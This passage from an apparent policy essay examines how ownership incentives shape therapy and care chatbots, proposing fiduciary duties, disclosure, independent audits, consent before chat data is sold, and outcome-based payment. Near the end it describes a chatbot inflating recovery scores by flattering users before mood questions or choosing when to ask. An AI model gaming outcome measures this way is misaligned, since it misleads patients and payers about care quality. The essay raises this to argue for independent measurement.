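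Fiduciary duties would also be hard to enforce. Users would have to prove what a company tuned its AI for, and the company holds the records. If nobody was harmed, there is no loss to compensate, although courts can make a disloyal trustee give up her profits. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would replace stronger regulation. Lange proposes the duties in addition to regulation, and only for assistants that people use over a long period.

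The argument may also count against ordinary paid therapy. A therapist paid by the session gains when a patient keeps coming, and professional rules manage that conflict without forbidding it. Lange replies that a professional's pay is separate from her judgment, while an AI tuned for engagement has the owner's interest built into its behavior. This reply is convincing for a chatbot trained to increase return visits, but less so for one trained on clinicians' judgments and sold for a monthly fee, because its owner's conflict is much like the therapist's.

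### Disclosure and audits

A chatbot could tell users when it recommends a clinic owned by the same company that owns the chatbot, which would cost almost nothing. Vrijhoef and Boot (2026) argue in *Lifecycle regulation of private equity in healthcare* that transparency is a reasonable minimum because it burdens companies fairly little, whereas stricter limits can discourage investment where care is scarce.

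Most ownership laws require disclosure to regulators and the public, not to a patient in the middle of a conversation. By March 2027, clinics and MSOs in Vermont must report any private equity owners and provide a chart of their sister companies. Businesses that treat Vermonters only through telehealth, including many online therapy companies, are exempt. A company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year.

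Knowing the owner helps only if patients can go elsewhere, as Erlei's experiment with disclosed objectives suggests.

Companies can also influence an AI that they don't own. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes businesses that write and place web content so that chatbots will recommend their clients' products. A chain of rehab centers could do the same, and a label showing who owns the chatbot would not reveal it. The paper is about shopping, but it proposes disclosure within each answer and audits in which outsiders test the system without seeing inside it, and both would suit care AI.

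A published escalation threshold means little by itself, because its effect depends on how accurately the AI estimates risk. Suppose a company promises to refer users to a clinician if they have more than a 15 percent chance of needing one, but its AI underestimates everyone's chance by half. Someone whose real chance is 28 percent gets a score of 14 and stays with the chatbot. The company has kept its promise, but its real threshold is 30 percent. Publishing the threshold might also help some users learn what to say to avoid a referral, including suicidal people who fear a visit from the police.

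Error rates would be more useful. Independent clinicians could estimate them from random samples, as with insurers' denials of care. They could check how many of the people a chatbot handled itself had needed a clinician, and how many of those it handed over to a clinician had unnecessary visits.

The auditor has to be independent, unlike the Doctronic doctors who checked their own company's AI in Utah. Lange proposes reviewers who have no commercial ties to the developer, can examine its training data and monitoring, and may publish what they find. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires yearly audits of the largest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). The law would probably not cover a therapy company that builds on another developer's model.

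### When a company sells its users' conversations

An owner's promises about data may not outlast its ownership. Character.AI, a companion app, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

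In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. A company that adult users never chose would then hold their conversations with chatbots, including any about an affair or a suicide attempt.

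Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy promised not to transfer personal data, the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman and consider the effect on users before it approves a sale that breaks the promise. But many privacy policies allow a transfer when the business changes hands, and this review doesn't apply to them.

The health privacy law HIPAA covers providers and insurers but usually not companion apps. Even where it applies, a provider can generally pass its records to another provider that buys the business, without asking patients again. UHS didn't need to rely on this rule for Talkspace's records, because it bought the whole company.

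In theory, a joint owner could outbid other buyers for old conversations because it can use them to find patients. Suppose an app has a million former users, and a company with clinics persuades one in a hundred of them to book ten visits, at a profit of $60 per visit. The company would earn $6 million from the conversations, which a buyer without clinics could not earn.

Vrijhoef and Boot want regulators to monitor private equity owners through the sale of a company, when the pressure to raise its value is strongest. They propose early disclosure and plans to keep care going. For care AI, a regulator could also require users to agree again before a new owner reads their conversations or trains AI on them.

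### Paying for results

Most of these rules are meant to restrain owners who profit from the wrong behavior. A payer could instead change the incentive by paying for patients' recovery. Medicare is trying a version of this in its ACCESS model, a voluntary ten-year program announced in December 2025 with a planned start in July 2026. The program pays companies that use technology to manage conditions including depression and anxiety, with the full amount paid only if enough patients improve.

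The earlier threshold example shows how this could work. The capitated owner loses $120 on each visit and expects to pay $400 when it keeps someone who needed a clinician, so its threshold is 0.30. Suppose people who need a clinician recover only if they see one, and the payer adds a $400 bonus for each of these recoveries. Keeping someone who needs care now costs the owner $800, so its threshold falls to 0.15, the best threshold for society. If only half of them recover after a visit, the bonus must be $800 to have the same effect.

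Adding the same bonus to fee-for-service would change nothing, because an owner paid per visit already hands every patient over. For the bonus to have an effect, the payer would have to replace the visit fee with it.

Real payers can't see who needed care, so they would have to pay for improvement on a questionnaire. But many people improve without treatment. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved about 43 percent as much as those given the chatbot, so a payer that rewarded the whole improvement would be paying partly for changes that would probably have happened anyway. An owner could exploit this by recruiting people during a bad week and avoiding those with long-standing illness.

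The company could also fail to track people who quit. If 1,000 people start, 400 quit and 360 of the rest recover, it can report a recovery rate of 60 percent. If none of those who quit recovered, the real rate is 36 percent.

A chatbot that asks the questions itself could also raise the score by, for example, congratulating users on their progress just before asking about their mood, or asking on a Saturday instead of a Monday. This could happen without anyone planning it if developers test different versions and keep the one with the best results.

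Payers could prevent much of this by having someone else measure the results. An independent team could contact a random sample of everyone who started, including those who quit, and compare them with similar people on a waiting list. Interviewing 1,000 users at $20 each would cost $20,000 and estimate the recovery rate to within about three percentage points, if most of them answered.
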